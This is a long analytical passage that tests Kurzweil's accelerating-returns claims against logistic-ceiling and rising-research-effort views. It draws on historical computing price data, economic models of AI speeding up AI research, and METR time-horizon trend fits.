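a(1 − p) + bq

While performance is far below its ceiling, a(1 − p) stays close to a. As q rises from 0 towards 1, the total increases towards a + b, and the ratio curves upward on a logarithmic graph. Modis is therefore right that an upward bend doesn't prove a double exponential.

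But his explanation still allows fast growth. On Kurzweil's figures, the growth rate rose from a third of a doubling per year to one doubling per year. Since performance's growth rate, a(1 − p), can only shrink, falling costs must have supplied the other two-thirds. That alone would double price-performance every 18 months after performance stops improving, as long as cost keeps falling towards zero.

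### The criticism from Malthus

Kurzweil calls the objection that exponential growth runs out of resources "the criticism from Malthus," after the economist who warned that population would outgrow the food supply. He accepts that a growing rabbit population runs out of resources, but thinks technology is different because its resources are "relatively unbounded." One is the growing "order" of the process itself, meaning that each generation supplies better tools for the next, as when engineers use computers to design chips. The other is the "chaos" of the surroundings, which in technology means the human ingenuity and changing markets that keep producing new options to try.

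The two resources Kurzweil calls unbounded, better design tools and clever engineers, are sources of ideas. Rabbits stop multiplying when they run out of grass, and technology still needs energy, materials and money however good the tools and engineers are. Kurzweil's model needs money to grow exponentially to produce its double exponential, but money isn't on his list of unbounded resources. The list is a better answer to the objection that inventors will run out of things to try than to Modis's objection that the market will fill up.

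In a passage of *The Singularity Is Near* that Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints, Kurzweil argues that computation needs very little matter and energy in principle. Reversible logic, which recycles the energy of each step, would need fresh energy only to send out results and correct errors. He also calculates that capturing 0.03% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would meet a projected world energy demand of 30 trillion watts in 2030.

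He then estimates how much an ideal one-kilogram computer could do. Its roughly 10²⁵ atoms could store about 10²⁷ bits. Each bit could change at least 10¹⁵ times per second, which gives about 10⁴² calculations per second, or some 10¹⁶ times the combined capacity of all human brains. Letting the computer run hot could raise this by a factor of up to 10⁸. For all the matter and energy in the solar system, he estimates at least 10⁷⁰ calculations per second.

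These figures support his claim that physics won't stop the growth of computing before 2045. But his 2001 essay also says that computing won't approach its physical limits this century, which conflicts with his formula. Under the formula, $1,000 would buy 10⁴² calculations per second by about 2078 and more than 10⁵⁸ by 2100. Even with hot computers, $1,000 would have to buy over 200,000 tonnes of perfectly organized machinery to reach the 2100 figure. By about 2113, it would buy the capacity of the entire solar system.

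Ordinary exponential growth fits Kurzweil's promise of a century without physical limits better than double exponential growth does. If price-performance doubled every year from 10¹⁶ in 2023, it would reach 10⁴² only around 2109. Kurzweil therefore can't easily keep both the double exponential and that promise.

### What would count as a failed succession

If a new paradigm can always turn up later, nothing that happens to the current one could prove Kurzweil wrong. He told Lanier, for example, that transport is "resting at the top of an S-curve" because communication now serves many of the purposes for which people used to travel, though he also expects new paradigms in transport eventually. He may well be right about the shift in demand, but if such a shift can end progress in transport, it could do the same in computing, as Modis expects.

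Kurzweil responds that the exponential trend applies specifically to processing and moving information, whereas his 2001 essay applies the law to all technology. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it means he can no longer use a general law of evolution to explain why computing should not level off as transport did.

The choice of measure raises a similar problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, notes in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that *The Singularity Is Near* used a 2002 industry roadmap to project clock speeds to 2016, but actual speeds fell well short. MIRI finds it reasonable that Kurzweil usually relies on price-performance instead. But he has to keep to that measure even if it flattens while another continues to rise.

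He also needs some limit on how long a pause can last, because he accepts that growth levels off as a paradigm matures. His historical figures suggest one, since the slowest doubling time he gives for the twentieth century is three years. If chipmakers could no longer shrink transistors, and the doubling time for price-performance then stayed above three years for a decade or longer, growth would be slower than in the era of mechanical calculators, and it would be fair to say that the succession had failed.

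The double exponential can fail much sooner because it requires the doubling time to keep getting shorter. A doubling time that stays the same for a few decades would refute it, even if exponential growth continues.

### Kurzweil's restatement in 2024

In the introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) still expects exponential growth to continue after transistors reach their physical limits and "new technologies" replace them, but he doesn't say there which technologies these will be. Transistors on integrated circuits are thus still the current paradigm, although in 2001 he had said that Moore's law would end by 2019. By 2005 he was reporting that the expected end had moved from 2002, in the earliest estimates, to 2022, according to Intel.

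The growth Kurzweil describes is now an ordinary exponential. His new graph covers 1939 to 2023, and he calls the trend a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, where a double exponential would curve upward. He gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. In 2006 he still described double exponential growth, with price-performance doubling every year, and his old formula implies a doubling time of about eleven months by 2023.

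Part of the change comes from the choice of machines. The new graph shows the best price-performance achieved, which is a clearer rule than picking famous computers and a better answer to Lanier's question about biased selection. It also starts with programmable computers, to make the machines more comparable, which leaves out most of the early decades when progress was slowest. Those decades accounted for much of the upward bend in the 2001 graph.

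The 2024 figures hint at acceleration. Kurzweil writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005 and 1.6 trillion times as much as in 1959. Taking 2023 as the end point, price-performance doubled about every 20 months from 1959 to 2005 and every 16 months after that. In 2006 he said he had seen 24 doublings since entering MIT in 1965, which is also about one every 20 months. But such comparisons depend heavily on single machines. If the 2005 figure were too low by a factor of two, correcting it would remove almost half the difference between the two doubling times.

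Some people still defend a faster-than-exponential curve. A post on the forum LessWrong, *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, argues that anyone who used an exponential trend to forecast a decade ahead, at any point in the last hundred years, would have been consistently wrong. But an exponential forecast from 2005, using the one-year doubling time Kurzweil gave then, would have been too optimistic. It would have predicted a 260,000-fold improvement by 2023, more than 20 times the improvement he reports.

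Dropping the double exponential would slow the growth Kurzweil predicts, but it wouldn't refute his main claim. A doubling every sixteen months is still very fast, and well within the three-year limit that his history suggests. This growth can't confirm his claim about successive paradigms, because since 2001 it has come from the same integrated circuits that he expected to reach their limits by 2019.

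## The view that steady growth is bought with ever more effort

Kurzweil's feedback model produces steady exponential growth only if discoveries don't get harder to make. A third view is that they do get harder, and that computing kept its pace because the industry kept adding researchers and building costlier factories. On this view, computing has no natural limit, but its progress doesn't sustain itself either, and its future depends on how fast the effort behind it can grow. However, two scholars who checked the records found that past growth was less steady than it appears in the usual graphs.

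### Tuomi's case against a single exponential

Ilkka Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, claims that Moore's law can't end because it never accurately described the chip industry. He begins with the evidence Moore gave in 1975 for his old forecast of 65,000 components. Moore found that chips had grown about 20-fold in size and that components had become about 32 times denser, which together explain a 640-fold increase. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness." But the memory chip he used to confirm the forecast held 16,384 bits, and Tuomi argues that it had far fewer than 64,000 components. Intel stopped making it after a few months.

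Tuomi then plots every variant of Intel's microprocessors, whereas most graphs show one chip per generation. The number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The count then jumped when Intel began to put memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. In 1998, for example, the Celeron chip went from 7.5 million to 19 million transistors within a few months, and all the added transistors were for memory.

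His figures refute the popular 18-month version of Moore's law, which would have given the Pentium 4 of 2000 about 1.4 billion more transistors than it had. They fit the two-year version that Moore proposed in 1975 much better. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million, a doubling every 24 or 25 months. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives an average growth rate of 34% a year for almost the same numbers, again a doubling about every two years. Tuomi also makes the later growth look slower by including every variant. A cheap or mobile version released late in a family's life adds a date to the graph but few extra transistors, and Intel sold the Pentium II in 18 versions.

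Prices matter more for Kurzweil's claim. Tuomi collects studies that adjust computer prices for quality, usually by estimating what buyers pay for features such as memory and processor speed. He concludes that the price of computing never halved every 18 months. However, all his halving times are too long because of a mistake in converting percentages:

| Prices studied | Fall per year | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
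|---|---|---|---|
| Studies available around 1990, slowest | 20% | 45 months | 37 months |
| Studies available around 1990, fastest | 30% | 32 months | 23 months |
| Desktop computers, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktop computers, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000, another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

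A price that falls by 41% a year keeps 59% of its value, so it halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.59 years, or about 16 months. Tuomi's 24 months is how long something that grows by 41% a year takes to double. With the correct figures, desktop prices in the late 1990s did halve faster than every 18 months. The halving time also shortened from 42 months to 16 over two decades, which is the kind of acceleration Kurzweil describes.

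The last two rows of the table cover almost the same years, but their halving times differ by a factor of nearly three, which is a good reason not to count the table in his favor. Tuomi is right that economists hadn't settled how to measure the quality of a computer, so the price data can't establish a smooth exponential either.

Tuomi addressed the argument directly to Kurzweil in *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003), and Kurzweil replied that September, defending the exponential growth of computing as real. His general theory holds that each technology follows its own S-curve, so he has no reason to expect equal doubling times within one family of chips. This is a fair answer to Tuomi's figures of 22, 33 and 54 months. It also makes the exponential less useful as a forecast, because a trend that holds only on average over several decades is a weak guide to the next decade.

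### Nordhaus and the break around 1944

The Yale economist William Nordhaus studied a much longer period in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He compiled the performance and cost of 253 devices, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic in 1850 to the computers of 2006. He set the speed of manual calculation at 1. He measured early machines mostly by the time they took to add numbers, and later ones by the time they took to run standard programs. His costs include the purchase price, spread over the machine's life, and operating expenses.

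Over the whole period, the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, or 19% a year. But hardly any of that fall happened before the Second World War:

| Typical machines compared | Price fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work to late 19th century | 3.8% | 18 years |
| Late 19th century to 1900–1939 | 1.1% | 63 years |
| 1900–1939 to 1940s | 5.3% | 13 years |
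| 1940s to 1950s | 38.9% | 21 months |
| 1950s to 1960s | 42.7% | 19 months |
| 1960s to 1970s | 31.1% | 27 months |
| 1970s to 1980s | 28.8% | 29 months |
| 1980s to 1990s | 74.2% | 11 months |
| 1990s to 2000–2006 | 60.6% | 14 months |

Nordhaus uses logarithmic rates, so the halving time in years is 0.693 divided by the rate. A statistical test puts the most likely break in the trend at 1944, although it can't distinguish that year from the years around it. He estimates that before then computing became about 3% more productive each year, roughly as fast as the rest of the economy. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), put the improvement over the century before the war at perhaps tenfold.

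Growth of 3% a year is very hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's curve. It would give about a threefold improvement between 1900 and 1940, while his fitted formula implies a 6,000-fold improvement. Nordhaus warns that his early figures are rough. He considers the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for early machines can differ by a factor of three. But even errors of that size wouldn't close the gap. Some of it may arise because Kurzweil's measure, speed per $1,000, leaves out operating costs, and some because he chose famous machines, while Nordhaus's table uses the median of each period.

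If Nordhaus is right, the trend since 1900 consists of a nearly flat line and a steep one that meet in the 1940s. A smooth curve fitted through both will bend upward, and could make a single break look like a continually rising growth rate. The record after 1945 fits Kurzweil's view better, because growth was fast and perhaps accelerating. Nordhaus finds a second acceleration around 1985, and the only slow decade was the 1970s, when progress still ran at 22% a year by one of his estimates.

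The early figures also fit poorly with the idea that more money automatically means more progress. Manufacturers made about 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, yet the price of a calculation barely fell. Kurzweil's model, in which more spending on computing speeds up discovery, would predict a surge in progress. Production isn't research, but the same decades show that a growing industry can go a long time without a technique worth spending on. Vacuum tubes and wartime research budgets both arrived in the 1940s, and Nordhaus's series doesn't show how much each contributed.

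### More researchers for each doubling

In a 1979 paper that Tuomi discusses, Moore himself drew a second exponential, for the rising number of working hours that each month's new chips required. He calculated that if the cost of an hour rose by 10% a year, the total cost would double every two years, which means that the hours grew by almost 30% a year. Manufacturing costs hardly depended on a chip's complexity, so design was becoming the larger expense. Factories later became expensive too. In the mid-1980s Intel estimated that it would need $400 million of new facilities to stay a significant maker of memory chips, and it left that business. By 2002 a single new Intel factory cost $2 billion.

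*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, contains the best-known measurement. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it, and they calculate that number by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Transistor density grew at about the same rate from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but by the end of that period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6.8% a year.

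Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an older model by Jones that shows how rising effort and steady growth fit together. Let A be the level of a technology and L the number of researchers:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

A positive β means that improvements become harder as the technology advances. With λ = 1, the growth rate of A is L/A^β, so it stays constant only if L grows β times as fast as A. Transistor counts grew by about 34% a year and the number of researchers by 6.8%, which puts β at about 0.2. Each doubling of the transistor count then takes roughly 15% more researchers than the one before, which compounds over twenty-odd doublings to the 18-fold increase in researchers.

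The same equation separates this position from the other two by its elasticity, the percentage by which yearly progress, dA/dt, rises when A rises by 1% and the number of researchers stays fixed. In Kurzweil's basic model the elasticity is exactly 1, which gives exponential growth. On Modis's logistic curve it is 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the penetration, so it starts near 1 and reaches zero at the midpoint. For chips, the figures from Bloom and his coauthors give about 0.8, and nothing in the model makes it fall further.

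With an elasticity of 0.8, chips would have kept improving even if the industry had stopped adding researchers, but more and more slowly. The growth rate after t years would be its starting value divided by 1 + 0.068t. A doubling time of two years would lengthen to four years after about 15 years and to six after about 29. This would look much like the beginning of Modis's slowdown, but progress would have no ceiling, and growth could recover as soon as more researchers were hired.

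The 18-fold figure may overstate how hard it has become to increase density. Chip researchers also work on speed, power use and new kinds of products, and companies hire more of them when their markets grow, whether or not the next doubling requires it. Rival firms also duplicate each other's work, which corresponds to a λ below 1 and would make additional researchers less useful even if ideas weren't getting harder to find. But these points do little to support Kurzweil's model. If discoveries had stayed as easy as it assumes, that much extra effort should have made growth several times faster, but growth stayed about the same.

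It is less clear why the effort rose at just the rate that kept the doublings regular. One popular explanation, as Mollick (2006) describes it, is that Moore's law was self-fulfilling because companies turned its predictions into production goals and then met them. Mollick finds such praise for the law out of place given its actual record. Tuomi also rejects the idea that the law drove the industry. He credits demand from outside the industry, since calculators, larger computers, the IBM personal computer and the Web each gave chipmakers a new market when the old one was running short. His account resembles Modis's series of niches, but Tuomi sees a run of fortunate inventions rather than an orderly larger curve.

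### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made a related argument about science as a whole. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, he described a "complexity brake." The better scientists understand a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so progress slows. Allen's main example was human intelligence. He thought faster computers wouldn't bring about a Singularity without a new kind of software, and that writing it would require a deep understanding of the mind.

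Kurzweil answered in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that Allen had exaggerated the complexity of the brain. The brain's design has to fit into the human genome, which comes to about 50 million bytes after compression, and the brain repeats the same patterns of circuitry many times. This limits how long a description of the brain's initial design needs to be, but not how much work it takes to find one. A biologist who has the complete genome on a disk still has to discover how a brain develops from it, and Allen expected that work to get harder.

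Allen's brake is also a separate claim from the figures for chips. He could be right about neuroscience while price-performance keeps doubling, and the 6.8% yearly decline would remain a problem for Kurzweil even if the brain turned out to be simple. Engineers have since built very capable AI systems without first understanding the brain, which makes his example look weaker than his general point.

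### Whether AI can supply the effort

If growth depends on research effort, it should slow when the supply of new researchers does. AI systems might prevent this by doing the research themselves. Kurzweil's feedback would then work after all, because better computers would supply the extra effort that each improvement requires.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even though the human workforce and the computing power stay fixed. They consider research on algorithms, which reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

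- the growth in algorithmic efficiency that a given growth in research effort yields
- the increase in research effort from a one-point gain in AI capability
- the gain in capability from a given improvement in algorithms

They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests. They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set the last at about 6.5. The product exceeds 1 if each point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. One point is the difference between two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

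The paper estimates the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude improved by 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which gives the 9% figure. The paper considers the engineers' report very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive. At 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.6. A loop of that strength still adds to the progress made by human researchers and new chips, but it would fade without them.

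Such calculations should carry a wide margin of error. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note published by METR (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The research gain per point is the least certain of the three numbers, and it has probably been rising, since early chatbots helped researchers far less than current systems do.

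AI companies are using their own systems more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its engineers went from copying snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work for an eightfold rise in the code merged per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Simon Willison shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August (Willison, 2026). However, code and spending are inputs. They show that companies are adding effort very quickly, as both Kurzweil and his critics would expect, but they don't measure how much progress each dollar buys.

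A METR experiment came closer to measuring that, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each additional 1% of speed took people about 16 hours of work and cost about $2,500, and that they spent most of the time on ideas that failed. Six AI models then tried to improve an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 to spend, and made only small contributions.

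Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a harvesting robot that can quickly clear the low branches but leaves the apples higher up. Some kinds of improvement also have a low ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. AI could therefore cause a burst of progress that ends when the easy improvements run out, much like one of the small S-curves in Modis's account.

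Better algorithms may also depend on more computing power. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of its models. Many improvements also help only in very large models. In the extreme case the paper considers, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability unless training compute also grows. Progress from AI researchers' efforts would then still depend on chips and on money for data centers.

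The calculation leaves out research on chips, which the paper lists as future work. Feedback from that research could be considerably stronger, because transistor counts grew about five times as fast as the number of chip researchers, while algorithmic efficiency grew only about as fast as the effort behind it. If cheaper chips raised AI capability as much as better algorithms do, and price-performance followed transistor density, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 3% per point. Those are big assumptions, and the feedback would be slow because a new chip design needs a factory that takes years to build. AI would also have to make chip researchers more productive, and the gains Anthropic's engineers reported were in writing software.

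## Whether a ceiling can be found before growth slows

A ceiling has almost no effect on growth data until growth has slowed considerably, and by then most of the rise is over. Modis's objection to Kurzweil would be much more useful if earlier data showed where the ceiling is. Forecasters who fit a curve before growth slows can get very different answers after adding a few more months of data, as happened recently with AI systems.

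### What a falling growth rate reveals

Because a logistic curve's growth rate is a(1 − p), a forecaster who knows the initial rate, a, from early data and measures the current rate, g, can work out the penetration:

p = 1 − g/a

The ceiling is then 1/p times the current level.

| Fall in the growth rate | Penetration | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10-fold |
| 25% | 25% | 4-fold |
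| 50% | 50% | 2-fold |
| 75% | 75% | 1.3-fold |

When the growth rate halves, the doubling time doubles. If a quantity follows a single logistic curve and used to double every year but now doubles every two years, it is therefore at the curve's midpoint and has one doubling left.

On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls to half its initial value at the midpoint, when only one doubling remains. In 1975 Moore lengthened his doubling time from one year to two, so by this rule chips could gain only another factor of two. Instead, the transistor count of Intel's processors kept doubling about every two years and rose several thousandfold by 2000. Modis, who takes the longer doubling time as a hint of an S-curve, could reply that one small curve had given way to another. That may be right, but then a halved growth rate doesn't show where the larger curve's ceiling is.

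The growth rate can also halve without any ceiling, for example if improvements keep getting harder and the industry stops adding researchers. Even if there is a ceiling, how far away it is when the rate has halved depends on the shape of the curve. In the wider family of S-curves described earlier, the growth rate is proportional to 1 − (X/M)^ν, so it has halved when X/M equals 0.5^(1/ν). That is 71% of the ceiling for ν = 2, which leaves room for 1.4-fold growth, and 25% for ν = ½, which leaves room for fourfold growth.

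Even a large drop in the growth rate is hard to detect in historical data on computers. Nordhaus found that estimates for early machines can differ by a factor of three. Suppose the data contain one machine a year, a typical machine lies a factor of two above or below the trend, and the true doubling time is two years. The growth rate measured over a decade then has a standard error of about 22%, and the difference between the rates of two successive decades has a standard error of about 31%. If the growth rate halved, the drop would be only 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone produces differences of that size fairly often.

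The gap between the logistic curve and its exponential is no easier to see. Modis's 13% rule depends on a 15% gap being impossible to miss. That is reasonable for two smooth lines on an ordinary graph, but on a logarithmic axis a 15% gap is only a fifth as tall as a factor of two and a sixteenth as tall as a factor of ten. If the scatter is typically a factor of two, a forecaster would need about 100 machines from the same stage of growth for a 15% gap to be twice the error of their average, and Kurzweil had 49 for the whole twentieth century. With a scatter of a factor of ten, the forecaster would need more than 1,000.

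Even that calculation assumes that the forecaster knows exactly where the exponential would have gone, when in practice he has to estimate it from the same scattered data. The exponential exceeds the logistic by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the ceiling reached. This factor reaches two only at the midpoint and ten only at 90% of the ceiling. By the time the gap is as large as the scatter, at most a factor of two of growth remains.

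### How uncertain fitted ceilings are

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Modis measured how uncertain fitted ceilings are. He and Alain Debecker made some 35,000 fits to simulated data, varying the scatter of the data points and the portion of the curve they covered. They found that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error on the ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. In his 2007 paper, Modis gives the same 20% for a similar case, but with 95% confidence.

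When the data cover the first half of the curve, the true ceiling is twice the current level, so a 20% error puts the estimate between 1.6 and 2.4 times the current level. That is useful to a company that has sold half of all the units it will ever sell, but it comes too late to help settle whether growth in computing will stop after one more doubling or after forty. Also, few historical computers have figures accurate to 10%.

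The error estimates also assume that the forecaster has chosen the right curve and the right stretch of data. Modis gives his long-run population ceiling of 1.75 trillion a 75% margin of error at 90% confidence, or a range of about 440 billion to 3.1 trillion. His fit to twentieth-century data gives a ceiling of 9 billion, far below that range. The choice of starting date affects the ceiling much more here than the scatter that the simulations measure.

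Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis warns that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early as the data allow, and that scatter in the data makes this worse. He compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling, "within reason." This is sensible, but it relies heavily on the forecaster's judgment. One of his forecasts was still 18% too low ten years later.

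A bias towards low ceilings should lead forecasters to announce the end of growth too early more often than too late. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks such premature announcements are common. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), he accepts that no process grows forever but thinks this is of little use in debates about AI. Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling* summarizes his examples, which include official forecasts of solar power that were too low year after year. He chose the examples to make his case, so they can't show how often predictions of a slowdown are right.

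Epidemics are a fairer test because they end within months, so early estimates can be checked against the outcome. They are also one of Modis's examples of logistic growth. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* describes logistic fits to French cases from 4 to 20 March 2020. Leaving out the latest days changed the forecast much more than leaving out the earliest ones, yet R-squared stayed above 0.99. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size stabilized only when the data extended slightly past the turning point, when new cases peak.

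The 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto shows that the shape of the curve can be uncertain too. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fits the second wave with the Richards model, the family of S-curves with the exponent ν. The turning point was on 24 May.

| Data up to | Estimated ν | Estimated final number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 3.9 | 223 |
| 29 May | 1.6 | 271 |
| 2 June | 2.4 | 250 |
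| 6 June | 2.6 | 249 |

The estimate of the final number was within about 10% almost as soon as the turning point passed, which agrees well with Modis's simulations. But ν more than halved within four days and then rose again. As the earlier calculation showed, a change in ν of that size can greatly change the estimated ceiling if the data cover only the early part of the curve. Toronto's first wave also leveled off before the second began, so a correct ceiling for one wave didn't give the ceiling for the whole outbreak.

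### What shorter life cycles mean

Kurzweil and Modis also disagree about what to conclude when technologies replace one another faster and faster. Kurzweil takes ever shorter paradigms as a sign of acceleration, while Modis sees a series nearing its ceiling. His method of breaking a large logistic curve into smaller ones gives the following relation:

| Life cycle, relative to the longest | Penetration before the midpoint | Penetration after the midpoint |
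|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 0.30 | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| 0.41 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.70 | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |

Modis describes a laborer who loads boxes at a computer manufacturer and notices that product names change three times as often as before. Modis infers that a technology whose life cycles have shrunk to a third of their earlier length is about 87% exhausted. He applies the same method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP lasted longest, Vista lasted 57% as long as XP, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53% as long, so he concluded that Windows would soon be between 69% and 80% exhausted.

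The method can't show that a ceiling exists, because Modis derived the table from a curve that has one. Using it also requires knowing that the longest life cycle is already in the past. But Kurzweil's and Modis's interpretations differ in how much each new technology should add to performance. In Modis's full table, a rise from 6.9% to 9.1% of the ceiling and a rise from 90.9% to 93.1% correspond to equally short life cycles. The early rise increases the total by about a third, while the late one increases it by only 2%. If life cycles shorten and each technology still multiplies performance by a similar factor, growth is speeding up, as Kurzweil believes. If the gains shrink along with the life cycles, Modis is probably right.

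The paradigms on Kurzweil's list don't clearly get shorter. Relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors followed one another within about thirty years, but the integrated circuit is still in use more than sixty years after it appeared. Such a long life cycle would put computing near or before its midpoint by Modis's table, and would count as a slowdown by Kurzweil's reasoning. Either of them could get a different answer by counting generations of chips instead of whole paradigms.

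### A logistic curve fitted to AI time horizons

AI is a recent case in which forecasters can look for a ceiling while growth is still fast. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each AI system attempt the same tasks. It then estimates how the system's chance of success changes with the time the task takes people. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Time horizons appeared to grow exponentially for systems released from 2019 on, doubling about every seven months.

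Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The best fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, which meant that growth had already begun to slow. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the logistic curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

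The comparison favors the logistic curve because the two curves were fitted differently. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error of the horizons themselves, while METR fitted a straight line to their logarithms. A 10% error counts the same for every system on a logarithmic scale. On the original scale, it is 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, but only about half a minute for GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes. Once squared, the newer system's error counts about 1,000 times as much.

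A few systems from 2025 therefore largely determine the logistic fit, and the curve can be very wrong about older ones with little effect on its total error. A rough refit of the same curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute, under a tenth of what METR measured. The logarithmic scale suits these data better because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives confidence intervals for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that run from about half to about twice the estimate.

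Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of errors isn't fair. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one of their own. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

The ceiling of their curve is about three and a half hours. OpenAI's o3 came out seven weeks before the fitted midpoint and had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4 came out five weeks after it and had 109. Half the ceiling is therefore a little over 100 minutes, and the refit gives about the same. Later systems soon passed this level, although METR changed its tasks in January 2026, so not all the figures are directly comparable:

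| AI system | Released | Horizon on old tasks, minutes | Horizon on new tasks, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | not in the January table |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded the ceiling on the same tasks that Ge and colleagues used for their fit. This result isn't decisive, because its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. But in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's new set of tasks. Switching to the new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase METR reported for any system. Even if the switch raised Opus 4.6's horizon by the same proportion, its horizon on the old tasks would still have been more than 7 hours, over twice the fitted ceiling.

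Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so this figure can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed, but it is still far above three and a half hours.

The fit did show a slowdown, but it depended on very few systems. Horizons doubled about every 3.3 months from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3, then about every eight months from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By the growth-rate rule, a slowdown that large would put the trend well past the midpoint. But if Opus 4.5, released in the same month, replaces GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the second figure falls to about four and a half months. Changing one system removes most of the slowdown, much as the latest days of data changed the forecasts for the French epidemic.

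Growth may still have slowed somewhat. On the new tasks, horizons doubled about every 2.4 months from GPT-4o to o3 and about every 3.8 months from o3 to Opus 4.6. The growth-rate rule would now put the ceiling at roughly 30 hours, about nine times the earlier estimate. Changing the tasks also shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. That changed the measured growth rate by more than a logistic curve's growth rate falls by the time it reaches 13% of its ceiling.

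METR rejected a logistic fit because, while growth is still on the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can give "wildly different asymptotes," meaning ceilings. But its own exponential trend was too low. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and doubling every seven months, it would have predicted a time horizon of less than 4 hours for February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a researcher at METR, reports that forecasts made in mid-January felt much too conservative a month later.

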